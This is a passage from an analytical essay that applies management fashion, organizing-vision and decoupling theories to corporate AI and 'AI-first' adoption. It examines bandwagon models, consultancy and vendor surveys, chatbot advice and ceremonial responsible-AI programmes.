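*I* is the firm's own estimate of what it will gain or lose by adopting, *n* is the number of firms that had adopted by the end of the previous round, and *A* is ambiguity, or how unclear the returns are. If *A* is zero, only the firm's own estimate matters. Ambiguity goes further than the ordinary uncertainty of a roulette player, who knows the possible outcomes and the odds. A firm facing ambiguity may not know the odds, the options or even which outcome it should want.

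Suppose five firms are each considering reorganising their work around AI. The figures are in millions of dollars, so when *A* is 0.20, each earlier adoption makes joining in more attractive by the equivalent of $200,000.

| Firm | Own estimate (*I*) | Result when *A* = 0.20 | Result when *A* = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | +0.40 | Adopts in round 1 | Adopts in round 1 |
| Birch | −0.21 | −0.21 + 0.20 = −0.01, stays out | −0.21 + 0.22 = +0.01, adopts in round 2 |
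| Cedar | −0.40 | −0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20, stays out | −0.40 + 0.44 = +0.04, adopts in round 3 |
| Elm | −0.62 | −0.62 + 0.20 = −0.42, stays out | −0.62 + 0.66 = +0.04, adopts in round 4 |
| Fir | −0.80 | −0.80 + 0.20 = −0.60, stays out | −0.80 + 0.88 = +0.08, adopts in round 5 |

At the lower level of ambiguity, only Ash adopts. When ambiguity rises by a tenth, the pressure is just enough to make Birch adopt. That adds enough pressure to bring in Cedar, and so on until all five firms have adopted, though none has changed its own estimate. Four of the five adopt while expecting to lose money, and by their own estimates the group loses $1.63 million in total.

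The outcome also depends on how the estimates are spread out. If Cedar had expected to lose $500,000, the bandwagon would have stopped at two firms even with the higher ambiguity, because two adoptions add only $440,000 of pressure. It is therefore hard to infer much from adoption figures alone, since two industries with nearly the same opinion of a technique can end up with very different numbers of adopters.

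In their 1999 simulations of 20 firms, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson gave more weight to adopters with good reputations. Bandwagons spread furthest when these firms adopted first, though reputation made little difference at very low ambiguity. Some bandwagons started even when later firms could learn that earlier adopters had lost money.

These are simulations, and researchers can't look up *A* for a real industry. The rule also doesn't imply that followers are foolish. A firm may reasonably suspect that four competitors know something it doesn't, and it would then behave as if it feared looking odd. The model does show that wide adoption is weak evidence of value when returns are hard to judge. Staff can judge whether a chatbot drafts decent letters by trying it for a week. It is much harder to judge how a firm should reorganise in case AGI arrives in 2029, so a bandwagon seems more likely there.

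### AGI and "AI-first"

Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief, spread by fashion setters, that a management technique "leads rational management progress". AGI doesn't fit this definition because it is a predicted technology, not a management technique, and firms can't adopt it the way they adopted quality circles.

"Becoming AI-first" is a much better candidate for a management fashion than AGI. The phrase usually means redesigning work around AI and expecting staff to try AI before other ways of doing a job. Like "quality circle", it names a goal (higher productivity) and a way to reach it. It also sounds efficient and new, so it satisfies the norms of both rationality and progress.

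AGI could still matter to an AI-first fashion as part of its rhetoric. Fashion setters normally have to convince managers that their firm is falling short now. With AGI, they can instead warn a healthy firm that it will be hopelessly behind in three years, a claim managers can't check against their accounts. This is an inference from the theory, and counting how often firms mention AGI when they explain their AI programmes would help test it.

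There is little evidence that adopters share a belief in AGI, since Meta was the only large company in The Motley Fool's count to use AGI language in a 2026 annual report. Abrahamson allows a shared belief to be held by a small group, so developers and their investors might count. But most of them build or finance the technology, and the theory is about people who adopt techniques from others.

It is also unclear how far fashion setters are responsible. Developers started the AGI story, and they aren't on Abrahamson's list of fashion setters. However, Gartner and other advisers now sell guidance on AGI. If managers became enthusiastic about AI mainly by using it, or by listening to Sam Altman directly, the enthusiasm would have spread by another route. Abrahamson also excludes swings in popularity with other causes, such as a regulator requiring a technique and later dropping the requirement,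 so a bank that appoints an AI compliance officer because the law requires it is not following a fashion.

Nobody can yet tell whether belief in AI-first management will be short-lived. Talk of AI on earnings calls has risen rapidly, as it would in the early years of either a fashion or a permanent change.

AGI may fit better with a related theory about information technology. *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation* (Swanson and Ramiller, 1997) argues that a new technology spreads with the help of an "organizing vision", an idea that vendors, consultants, users and others develop together about how organisations should apply it. The vision helps people interpret the technology, makes adopting it seem legitimate, and mobilises the businesses and workers needed to supply and use it. Swanson and Ramiller think the vision matters from the beginning, whereas earlier researchers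 thought that the first adopters made their own rational choices and that social pressure came later. *Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world* (Swanson, Ramiller and Wang, 2025) found that information systems researchers had applied the theory to some 46 technologies, and asks whether newer ones cause problems for it.

Ramiller and Swanson (2003), in *Organizing Visions for Information Technology and the Information Systems Executive Response*, identified four things that executives pay attention to when responding to these visions. Kim and Miranda (2018), in *20 Years Old but Still a Teenager?*, list them as interpretability, plausibility, importance and discontinuity (how big a break with the past the technology would be). AGI does very well on importance and discontinuity, and progress in 2026 has made it more plausible. It does badly on interpretability because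 companies define it in incompatible ways and seldom explain what a customer should do about it.

AGI's vagueness could be a serious weakness. Kim and Miranda describe research on application service provision, in which firms rented software that a supplier ran for them. Its promoters never agreed on a coherent vision, which slowed adoption and eventually led to its demise. (Firms later adopted much the same arrangement as cloud software.) Belsunces Gonçalves, by contrast, thinks vagueness helps AGI attract investment. Both could be right, because investors can fund a vague idea but purchasing managers have to know what to buy. On this view, the idea of AGI would be more useful for raising money than for guiding adopters, who would need something more definite, like "AI-first".

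### The objection that AI works

Management fashion theory describes how beliefs spread, and a true belief can spread through fashion too. AI can be useful, as it is to a manager whose programmers finish a week's work in a day, and beliefs about it can still spread this way. Abrahamson and Fairchild, according to Aksom, stressed that calling something a fashion did not imply that it was dysfunctional, or that it wasn't. Job enrichment, for example, was a fashion even though it had good research behind it.

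A stronger version of the objection is that if firms adopt AI because they have measured the benefits, efficient choice explains their behaviour and fashion adds nothing. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, though most firms were still running pilots. This evidence fits either explanation, because firms may run pilots to find out whether AI works or, if they are following other firms, to have something to show.

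The history of the multi-divisional company suggests a way to tell whether firms are adopting AI because of fashion or expected returns. Researchers could check whether the firms that go AI-first are the ones with the most work that current models do well, such as programming and routine correspondence. If that was true of early adopters but not of later ones, the later ones were probably responding to something other than expected returns. Researchers could also check whether firms drop projects that fail their own tests.

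Even if AI were very capable, that would not show that a particular way of managing it works. An excellent coding model doesn't make it sensible to order every department to use AI daily, or to set department heads a target for the number of AI projects. According to *AI in Action*, a study of seven AI implementations, many organisations struggle to move from symbolic adoption to meaningful use. A manager whose programmers work faster with a coding model has good evidence that the model is useful, but little evidence that an AI-first programme would help the legal department.

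The theory also applies to safety. Responsible AI is a management technique in Abrahamson's sense, with a goal and a set of recommended means, and its returns are especially ambiguous because nobody can count the accidents it prevented. Firms might therefore adopt it mainly because others have, which need not be bad. Suppose the five firms in the example were considering a system for reporting AI failures that would cost most of them money but protect their customers. Under the higher ambiguity, four firms that would otherwise have refused to pay for the system would adopt it, and customers would be safer as long as the firms actually used it.

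## How consultancies, business media and vendors carry AGI to executives

Consultancies, business media and software vendors all sell executives ways to respond to AI, but they seldom use the term AGI. For example, OpenAI's charter is about AGI, but its announcement for business customers, *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), calls the product an "AI coworker" and does not mention AGI. An AI coworker might handle a customer's problem by looking up the account, checking the company's policies and filing an update, passing the case to a person only when necessary.

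OpenAI also tells these customers that the main limit on the value they get from AI is how they build and run their agents, not "model intelligence". This is easier to act on than a forecast that AGI is coming, which an executive can doubt, or believe and still wait. If the models are already good enough and the firm's own organisation is the problem, waiting looks like a mistake, and a consultant can help fix the problem. Abrahamson's fashion setters likewise point out a firm's shortcoming and then offer a technique to correct it.

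### Consultancies

Consultancies sell advice and are often paid to carry it out. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced multi-year alliances with four of them. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) help a client's leaders decide where to start and how to reorganise. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy, then connect OpenAI's software to the client's data and systems. Each firm is building teams that OpenAI will certify on its technology. In return, OpenAI gives them technical help, access to its researchers and some insight into its future products. Accenture is also a large OpenAI customer and has begun giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff.

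*OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) describes OpenAI's deals with the four consultancies as part of its fight to dominate the market for business AI. TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said it turned to consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the companies it needed to reach. Business customers brought in about 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the time, and its finance chief expected that share to approach 50% by the end of the year.

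The consultancies get work from AI, which BCG (2026) called "a significant and fast-growing share of our work" in its own announcement. They aren't tied to OpenAI. Quinn's *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* reports that all four had already made deals with its rivals, including Anthropic and Mistral. That probably makes them more impartial about which model a client should use, but it doesn't make them impartial about whether the client should delay the whole project for a year.

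OpenAI also supplied some of the wording. BCG's announcement quotes two sentences from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, in which he looks forward to bringing "AI coworkers to enterprises" and praises BCG's "transformation and global delivery expertise". McKinsey's announcement contains the same two sentences with McKinsey's name in place of BCG's, so a client can't learn much from them about either firm.

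Consultancies also publish surveys and maturity models, which place firms on a scale from backward to advanced. BCG's annual AI survey divides chief executives into Trailblazers, Pragmatists and Followers. BCG (2026) reports that Trailblazers' companies spend 60% of their AI budgets on retraining staff and put more than half of their 2026 AI investment into agents. Both figures can be true only if the two categories overlap or the budgets differ. Followers spend 24% on retraining and are about half as likely to use agents for a whole process. Few chief executives would want to tell their board that they are Followers, and moving up the scale means doing more of what BCG helps clients do. The scale doesn't show that Trailblazers do better because of AI, since richer and better-run companies may spend more on it.

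The same survey found that 94% of chief executives would keep investing in AI at current or higher levels even if it didn't pay off within a year. Half thought their own jobs depended on getting AI right in 2026. BCG presents the 94% figure as confidence, but it could equally mean that many chief executives don't feel free to stop. Apotheker (2026), a managing director at BCG, presented the survey in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, published on the World Economic Forum's website as part of its annual meeting coverage. Apotheker writes that chief executives now have to work out how to succeed with AI, rather than decide whether it is worth pursuing.

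Executives who wanted independent evidence had little to read, at least in the early years. Mackenzie, Salgado and colleagues (2025), in *What We Do Not Know*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of how businesses used OpenAI's GPT models and found only 42 from the first 22 months after ChatGPT's release. They excluded several fields, such as education and retail, so the full total was higher. They also excluded consultancies' reports. They cite an older observation that scholars must admit their solutions are inexact, while consultants assure clients that theirs are "best practices".

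### Business media

Business media earn money from readers and advertisers, and many also run events. Fortune, for example, holds conferences and has a "brand studio" for advertisers. A story about companies falling behind on AI can attract readers and give executives a reason to attend a conference on the subject. Rogelberg's *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026), a Fortune article, is sceptical of both consultants and chatbots, but it ends with an invitation to apply for Fortune's Innovation Forum in Detroit.

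Surveys by vendors and consultancies suit journalists because they are free to publish and come with a headline number. Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses, paid for a Harris Poll survey of 500 chief executives in Europe and the United States in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI. In the summary at the top of the article, however, Fortune wrote that most chief executives were worried about losing their jobs "to AI", which is a different fear. Fortune did tell its readers what Dataiku sells.

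A survey can also reach readers through news and advertising. In October 2026, Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reported that nearly four in five chief executives still had AI among their top investment priorities for the next three years. KPMG, an audit and advisory firm, had given more prominence to cybersecurity in its press release. Three weeks later, the Irish Examiner's *Irish chief executives prioritise AI but face challenges on delivery* (2026) covered the Irish results as sponsored content. An executive who saw both articles could easily mistake them for independent reports of the same trend.

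Two outlets published nearly the same text about a survey by Cisco, which makes networking equipment. CXO Insight ME's *New Cisco Research* reported that 65% of chief executives worldwide worried about investing too little in AI. Davison (2026), in *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on* (FOMO is "fear of missing out"), put the figure at 67%. Davison's figures may be for Africa, since the article appeared in a South African publication and quotes an African chief executive, but it describes only the worldwide sample of 2,500. Both versions say, but only below the headline, that companies lack the security controls to make AI work safely, and Davison's adds that the security and control of agents had become chief executives' top concern.

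### Vendors and the fear of missing out

Vendors gain most directly from urgency, because they lose sales when customers wait. Their surveys ask chief executives how they feel about AI, and the results often favour the sponsor's products. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the foreword to the company's survey (IBM, 2025) that leaders who hold back from AI have in effect made "a conscious business decision not to compete". Dataiku repeated its survey after a year and published the results as *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). Cisco presented its worldwide results in *How CEOs see AI in 2026*.

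| Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (AI, cloud services and consulting) | 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, February to April 2025 | 64% say the risk of falling behind makes them invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value |
| Dataiku (software for building and governing AI) | 900 chief executives of large companies in 8 countries, February to March 2026 | 65% worry more about investing too much in AI, 35% about investing too little |
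| Cisco (networks and other infrastructure) | 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries, 2026 | 65% fear their business is missing opportunities because it invests too little |

The two 2026 results are compatible, since the same person could honestly answer yes to Cisco's question and "too much" to Dataiku's. Cisco asked about missed opportunities, and a chief executive could agree without saying anything about the risk of overspending. Dataiku made people choose between investing too much while vendors compete and no leader has emerged, and investing too little while waiting for a winner. Each answer also suits its sponsor. Cisco sells the infrastructure that an executive worried about underinvesting would buy, and Dataiku's software works across several suppliers, which appeals to somebody afraid of choosing the wrong one.

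The sponsors' lists of priorities differ in the same way. Upgrading infrastructure came first in Cisco's survey, and security and governance came fifth. In Dataiku's, governance came first with 39%, ahead of the workforce with 34% and "orchestration" with 28%. Those shares add up to about 100%, so respondents probably had only three options, and Dataiku sells two of them. Whoever writes the questions can strongly influence what chief executives appear to want without inventing any results. Dataiku's release is also inconsistent, giving the worldwide share of chief executives under pressure from their boards as 62% in one place and 67% in another.

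IBM's finding is better evidence that fear affects spending, because the respondents admitted something unflattering. But the question was about "some technologies", not AI in particular, and only 37% agreed that it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". IBM also reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return, an awkward result for a company that sells AI.

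None of the three companies mentions AGI when presenting its results. They describe a fear of competitors who use AI better, which a chief executive could feel without any view on AGI. To link that fear to AGI, researchers would have to ask survey respondents when they expect AGI, then compare the fears of those who expect it soon with everyone else's.

When these surveys mention safety, they often present it as something to buy. Cisco calls the 13% of companies it considers most ready for AI "Pacesetters". It reports that 62% of them have fully integrated their uses of AI into their security and governance systems, compared with 28% of companies worldwide, and then invites readers to assess their own readiness. This could do some good by leading firms to buy better controls, even if their aim is to become Pacesetters.

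In other surveys, safety work appears as an obstacle. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% of 1,667 senior executives had seen governance, risk or compliance delay action on AI. Dataiku found that 51% of chief executives had delayed AI projects because they were unsure about regulation, up from 37% a year earlier. Some of these delays no doubt came from pointless paperwork and others may have come from safety investment, but neither survey separates the two.

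### A price claim reaches the fashion industry

In February 2025, Sam Altman published *Three Observations*, an essay about the economics of AGI. He began with OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone and wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view. He observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He also wrote that AGI safety would probably require some unpopular decisions and limits, although he wanted to give people more control over the technology as AGI approached.

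Nine months later the number appeared in BCG's *AI-First Companies Win the Future* (2025), a slide deck for fashion and luxury executives. A slide on why AI is a "strategic imperative in fashion" lists a "10x improvement in cost of use for a given level of AI". The footnote cites only "Sam Altman (February 2025)", without naming a publication or speech, so the slide's one source for how fast AI is getting cheaper is the head of a company that sells it.

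BCG's slide turns Altman's yearly rate of price decline, which may well have been right, into a single improvement and uses it to argue that now is the right time to act. The yearly rate also supports waiting. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, a fashion house that needs only today's level can wait 12 months and pay a tenth as much. BCG raises the question of whether to wait at the start of the deck. It has other arguments for acting now, such as a shortage of skilled staff, but the price trend isn't one of its better arguments.

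The slide omits both AGI and Altman's remark about safety. A later slide on product design lists five risks: designs that all look alike, less exclusivity, disputes over intellectual property, tension between AI and craftsmanship, and a weaker brand. These are sensible concerns for a fashion house, which could do little about the dangers of AGI. But BCG also expects clients to let agents make decisions autonomously. Those clients would need to guard against agents misleading customers or leaking their data, and the slide lists neither risk.

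BCG says its deck will help executives "cut through the hype". On the slide with Altman's number, it also says that competitors are "already deploying AI". Its evidence is that 64% of Fortune 500 brands had mentioned AI in earnings calls and reports. This statistic is even weaker than Altman's number, because a firm can mention AI without using it. If firms count mentions as adoptions, a bandwagon like the one in Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's model could start with hardly any adopters.

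No known chief executive's memo repeats Altman's number, so the number can be traced only as far as the consultancy. The phrase in the deck's title has a longer history.

### "AI-first" memos

Sundar Pichai wrote in 2016 that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first". In late April 2025, Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, told his staff the company would be "AI-first". BCG's deck came out that November, and the firm's February 2026 announcement promised to help clients with "an AI-first mindset". In this case the consultancy was passing on language that technology companies already used, much as Abrahamson describes fashion setters picking up techniques that began with managers.

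Other memos made similar demands without the phrase. In March 2025, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that using AI well was "a fundamental expectation", and that managers had to show that software couldn't do a job before they hired a person for it. In June, Andy Jassy told Amazon's staff that the company had more than 1,000 generative AI projects under way. Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray* recounts these memos and reports that von Ahn of Duolingo retreated within weeks after staff and users turned on him. In April 2026 he dropped a rule that had tied performance reviews to how much staff used AI, after they asked whether the company wanted AI for its own sake.

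Neither Lütke nor von Ahn based his argument on AGI. Von Ahn wrote that he would accept occasional small losses of quality in order to move quickly, which may be reasonable for a language app, where a bad exercise does little harm. The same losses could do more harm at a hospital or bank that copied the memo. The two companies also build their own software and can fix it quickly, but few of the firms in a consultancy's audience have that advantage.

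### Who sold TQM advice

Research on total quality management (TQM) gives some idea of who sells advice while an idea is popular. David and Strang (2006), in *When fashion is fleeting*, found that the firms offering TQM consulting during the boom tended to be generalists with weak links to its technical foundations. After the boom, the market came to include more specialists in quality control. Organisation theorists usually expect the reverse, with technical reasons mattering most at the start and social pressure taking over later. David and Strang think the pattern helps to explain why booms are so fragile and how a practice can survive one.

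The press simplified the study's findings. Governing's *TQM Fades PDQ* summed them up as "Blame consultants" and repeated the study's label for the opportunists, "fashion surfers". A Globe and Mail headline, listed in McGill University's *Professor Robert David's research on failing management trends receives widespread coverage* (2006), warned readers to beware of consultants "bearing fads". But a change in who was selling TQM doesn't show that the sellers caused the boom. A later paper by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, models consultants and client firms as having limited information and copying their most successful peers. It rejects the picture of consultants as "rhetorical wizards".

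Jung and Lee (2016), in *Crossing the management fashion border*, followed American total quality management (TQM) consultancies from 1992 to 2004, as a rival idea, business process re-engineering, became popular. In re-engineering, managers redesign a company's work from the top down using information technology. Andersen Consulting (now Accenture) reported $700 million of re-engineering sales in 1993. TQM consultancies were more likely to start selling re-engineering if they already had related skills, so they weren't all simply copying other firms. Other consultancies' choices had more influence during the boom than after it, when a firm's own skills became more important.

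The large consultancies selling AI today may be better prepared than the generalists who sold TQM. BCG's technology unit has nearly 3,000 technologists, engineers and designers, and OpenAI will certify its partners' teams. But someone certified to install an OpenAI agent may not be able to find out how it fails. If responsible AI follows the same course as TQM, firms that buy safety advice during the boom will often get it from generalists, and better advice will be easier to find afterwards. This is only an analogy, but researchers could test it by recording the backgrounds of people who sell AI governance advice today and doing the same in five years.

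### Chatbots as consultants

Executives can now ask a chatbot for the advice they used to buy from a consultancy. According to Rogelberg, researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona tested such advice by running seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, through 15,000 simulations. Each model had to choose between two ways of handling a problem at work, such as pursuing short-term or long-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. The models usually clustered around the same answer, a pattern the team named "trendslop", although the researchers had expected the choices to vary with the details of the company. In many cases, the answers still clustered when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons.

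According to the researchers, models learn the good and bad associations that words have in their training text. "Augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated, so the models tend to recommend augmentation. If that is right, models learn the language of consultancies and business media during training and then repeat it to executives as advice about their own firms.

Giving the same answer repeatedly isn't always a mistake, though. Long-term investment might be the better choice in most of the scenarios, in which case a good human adviser would keep recommending it too. The study would be more convincing if it showed that the models kept to the fashionable answer even when experts agreed that the details favored a different one. The newest models may also do better than GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. The study also didn't test whether models recommend going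 AI-first or exaggerate how close AGI is. Their preference for assisting workers over replacing them is, if anything, more cautious than some of the memos.

Still, chatbots seem to be joining the same circuit. One of the links in BCG's fashion deck carries the tag that ChatGPT adds to links it provides, so someone working on the deck probably found the linked article through the chatbot. BCG also advises fashion brands to influence what chatbots say about them by publishing authoritative content and improving their presence on sites that models draw on, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Anyone selling a management technique could use the same methods.

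### Scepticism in the same channels

Consultancies and business media also spread bad news about AI. In the best-known example, Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT reported in August 2025 that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no measurable return, despite $30 billion to $40 billion in spending. According to Emerging Europe, Challapally blamed a "learning gap" rather than the models. Firms hadn't fitted the technology into how they worked, and staff often used ChatGPT on their own initiative while the official pilots stalled.

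The 95% figure is much less reliable than its fame suggests. The team reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers, many of them at conferences. Public information seldom shows how a project affected profits, and a pilot can save time that nobody measures. The failure rate also depends on which organisations are counted. According to the report, 20% of organisations had piloted task-specific AI tools and 5% had put them into production, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot reached production. The report's proposed solution also included AI agents that learn, and the group behind the report develops technology for networks of AI agents.

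Many readers saw MIT's 95% figure in a Fortune headline that said the pilots were "failing", which is a stronger claim than that nobody had measured a return. Fortune had published Dataiku's findings about frightened chief executives three months earlier. The MIT figure is also dated, because the models of late 2026 can do far more than those in the pilots. IBM reported that 25% of initiatives met expectations. That figure is from the same year as MIT's and uses a different measure, but it also suggests that most early projects disappointed the people who paid for them.

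Some consultancies also warn their clients about the cost of AI. In July 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY published *The reckoning over AI cost and value has begun*, which also reminds executives that waiting is expensive by asking them to weigh the costs of acting on AI against "the price of inaction".

Emergn, a firm that advises companies on change, commissioned a survey of 751 large organisations. Consultancy.uk's *Consultancies at risk of contributing to AI change fatigue* (2025) reports that 87% said consultancies didn't ease the fatigue caused by constant change, and 37% said consultancies added to their problems. Emergn's chief executive, Alex Adamopoulos, called it a delusion to think that adopting advanced technology is itself a sign of advancement. He said companies needed "an AI-First mindset" that took account of training and skills. The researchers concluded that companies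 still needed outside partners, provided they were the right ones.

Warnings also come from inside firms, where they can be hard to deliver. In *"The Wizard" of AI*, Vogel (2026) describes leading a research team at a technology company whose chief technical officer had bought an AI coding tool for about 13,000 engineers. Fewer than half had tried it. The team found that only the most junior engineers thought it useful, while experienced ones compared its work to an intern's. During the three weeks of research, senior managers looked for flaws in the team's methods and pressed for positive findings. Vogel writes that the team never altered its data but softened its language, in this project and in others.

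This is one person's account, and Vogel now runs the kind of research firm that companies might hire for such evaluations. Her team was also evaluating the tools of 2025, but the pressure she describes didn't depend on how good they were. One tool for taking meeting notes made errors that could have left the wrong people responsible for tasks if nobody checked. The company adopted every tool her team evaluated, if it hadn't already, and Vogel could not tell whether anyone acted on the team's cautions or even passed them to senior management.

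## Ceremonial and substantive adoption

The evaluations by Vogel's team may have been useful to the company even if nobody acted on the team's warnings, because the company could tell its staff, its customers or a court that it had checked its AI tools. Organisation theorists have studied this kind of benefit since the 1970s.

### Why firms adopt structures they don't use

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) separates an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure consists of departments, job titles, programmes and official policies. Researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that people broke rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to control anything, whereas most theorists thought large organisations had formal structures because they needed them to coordinate complicated work.

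Meyer and Rowan argued that laws, professions and public opinion establish which departments and procedures a proper organisation has. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, meaning that the people whose support it needs accept it as proper and competent. Legitimacy makes it easier for the organisation to borrow money, attract staff and defend itself against charges of negligence, whether or not the procedures work. They called the beliefs behind these structures "myths", although some of the procedures may work well.

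Even unenforced No Smoking signs help protect a building's owner from charges of negligence. An economic analysis that nobody at a company reads or believes can still reassure investors, and if the company's plans fail, managers can point to it as evidence that they were careful. A bank whose chatbot misled customers could use a risk assessment in the same way.

Organisations can't always do what their formal structures require, because general rules often suit particular jobs badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. An organisation that refused to adopt the expected structure would lose support, and so would one that admitted its structure was for show. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep the structure but don't make the work follow it, which is called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer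 and Rowan wrote that hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Accreditors and trustees go along with this by accepting credentials at face value, since an inspection would suggest that they didn't trust the people inside.

Decoupling is harder when outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but can't as easily discredit a high school graduate. Customers can judge the accuracy of a bank's chatbot because they notice wrong answers. Protection against rare and severe harm is harder to judge, since a year without a disaster could be due to good controls or to luck. If the theory is right, ceremonial adoption should be more common in work on severe harms than in everyday quality checks.

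### Two kinds of gap

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) divides decoupling into two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. Suppose a bank requires clerks to check every letter its chatbot drafts, but expects each clerk to approve 1,000 in an eight-hour day. That leaves about 29 seconds per letter, so the clerks soon click "approve" without reading.

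In means-ends decoupling, an organisation carries out a policy but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. For example, a developer might test whether each new model could help somebody make a pathogen, and hold back any model that fails. If the test consists only of textbook questions, but the hard part of making a pathogen is the laboratory work, a dangerous model could pass even though the staff had done everything the policy required.

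Bromley and Powell think means-ends decoupling is now the more common and more consequential kind of decoupling. Organisations face more pressure to be transparent, so an unused policy looks like a moral failure, which gives them good reason to carry it out. They then try to monitor work whose connection to the goal is unclear. As a result, their internal structures become more complicated, they keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from their main goals.

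In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) looked for both kinds of decoupling in a random sample of 200 nonprofit organisations around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some lacked the will or the skills to use their plans. Others planned routinely but didn't connect the planning closely to their mission. The documents that directors called strategic plans varied enormously, so a survey that asked only whether an organisation had a plan would have missed most of the important differences. Surveys that ask companies whether they have a responsible AI policy have the same weakness.

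Closing one gap can widen the other. A regulator worried about the bank's unread letters might require a signed checklist for each letter. Inspectors could easily confirm that the clerks had signed, but clerks who concentrated on the checklist might miss errors it didn't cover.

### The people who close the gap or keep it open

*Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviews earlier research and finds that both kinds of decoupling help explain why many organisations struggle with responsible AI. AI practitioners play a key role because they can advance responsible AI or hold it back. Some act as "institutional entrepreneurs", who try to establish a new practice, and others as "custodians", who maintain existing arrangements.

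In *Striving for Responsible AI*, Thuis and Levina (2025) followed a European telecommunications company for three years as it created a governance officer, an ethical council and a software platform meant to govern how staff developed AI. Staff frequently used the platform in ways that didn't match its purpose, which illustrates the gap between policy and practice.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly about ethics, but product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics workers generally couldn't require changes before a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

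The ethics workers relied on persuasion instead. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Several had more success when teams consulted them early in the design, but many teams waited until just before launch, when changes were expensive. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. These workers were trying to be Horneber's entrepreneurs. A director at a large technology company sounds more like a custodian. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because his company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

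Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may include too many frustrated people who wanted to talk, or too few people with the worst experiences. Either way, the interviews show how an ethics team can be busy and sincere without changing a product, but not how often that happens.

### Ceremony, deceit and incapacity

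A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence people generate through ceremony "is in no way fraudulent". Staff usually assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, so nobody checks whether the procedure works.

Recent writers disagree about how to classify "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate their use of AI. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, calls it strategic deception and includes the case of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), which concerns Chinese companies, treats it as a form of decoupling. An unsupported pledge could be either deception or decoupling, depending on what managers knew when they published it.

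In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) tried to distinguish deliberate gaps between policy and practice from accidental ones. They studied how 17 multinational companies carried out policies on corporate social responsibility (CSR), the good a firm does for society beyond its economic and legal duties. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and unions, and compared companies in the same industry that had carried out their policies to different degrees.

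Crilly and colleagues found that where outsiders knew much less than managers about a firm's practices, decoupling was deliberate and depended on how managers saw their interests. They call this "faking it". Where outsiders made conflicting demands, managers who disagreed about how to respond were more likely to be "muddling through", with different parts of the firm trying their own solutions and nobody planning the gap between policy and practice. The researchers chose the companies partly because some had decoupled, so the study doesn't show how common either pattern is. Both conditions apply to AI safety, since outsiders can seldom see a firm's controls, and investors may want speed while regulators want documentation.

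Gaps between principle and practice also arise among people strongly committed to their work. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees often had sincere ethical commitments, but their professions and employers influenced which problems they noticed and could act on. For instance, some systems search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking that also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator might accept the resulting false alarms to find more victims, while somebody who supports survivors might worry about exposing innocent people to the police.

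| Explanation | What managers know | Evidence to look for | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | They assume that the practice works | Nobody collects or asks for results | Measuring results |
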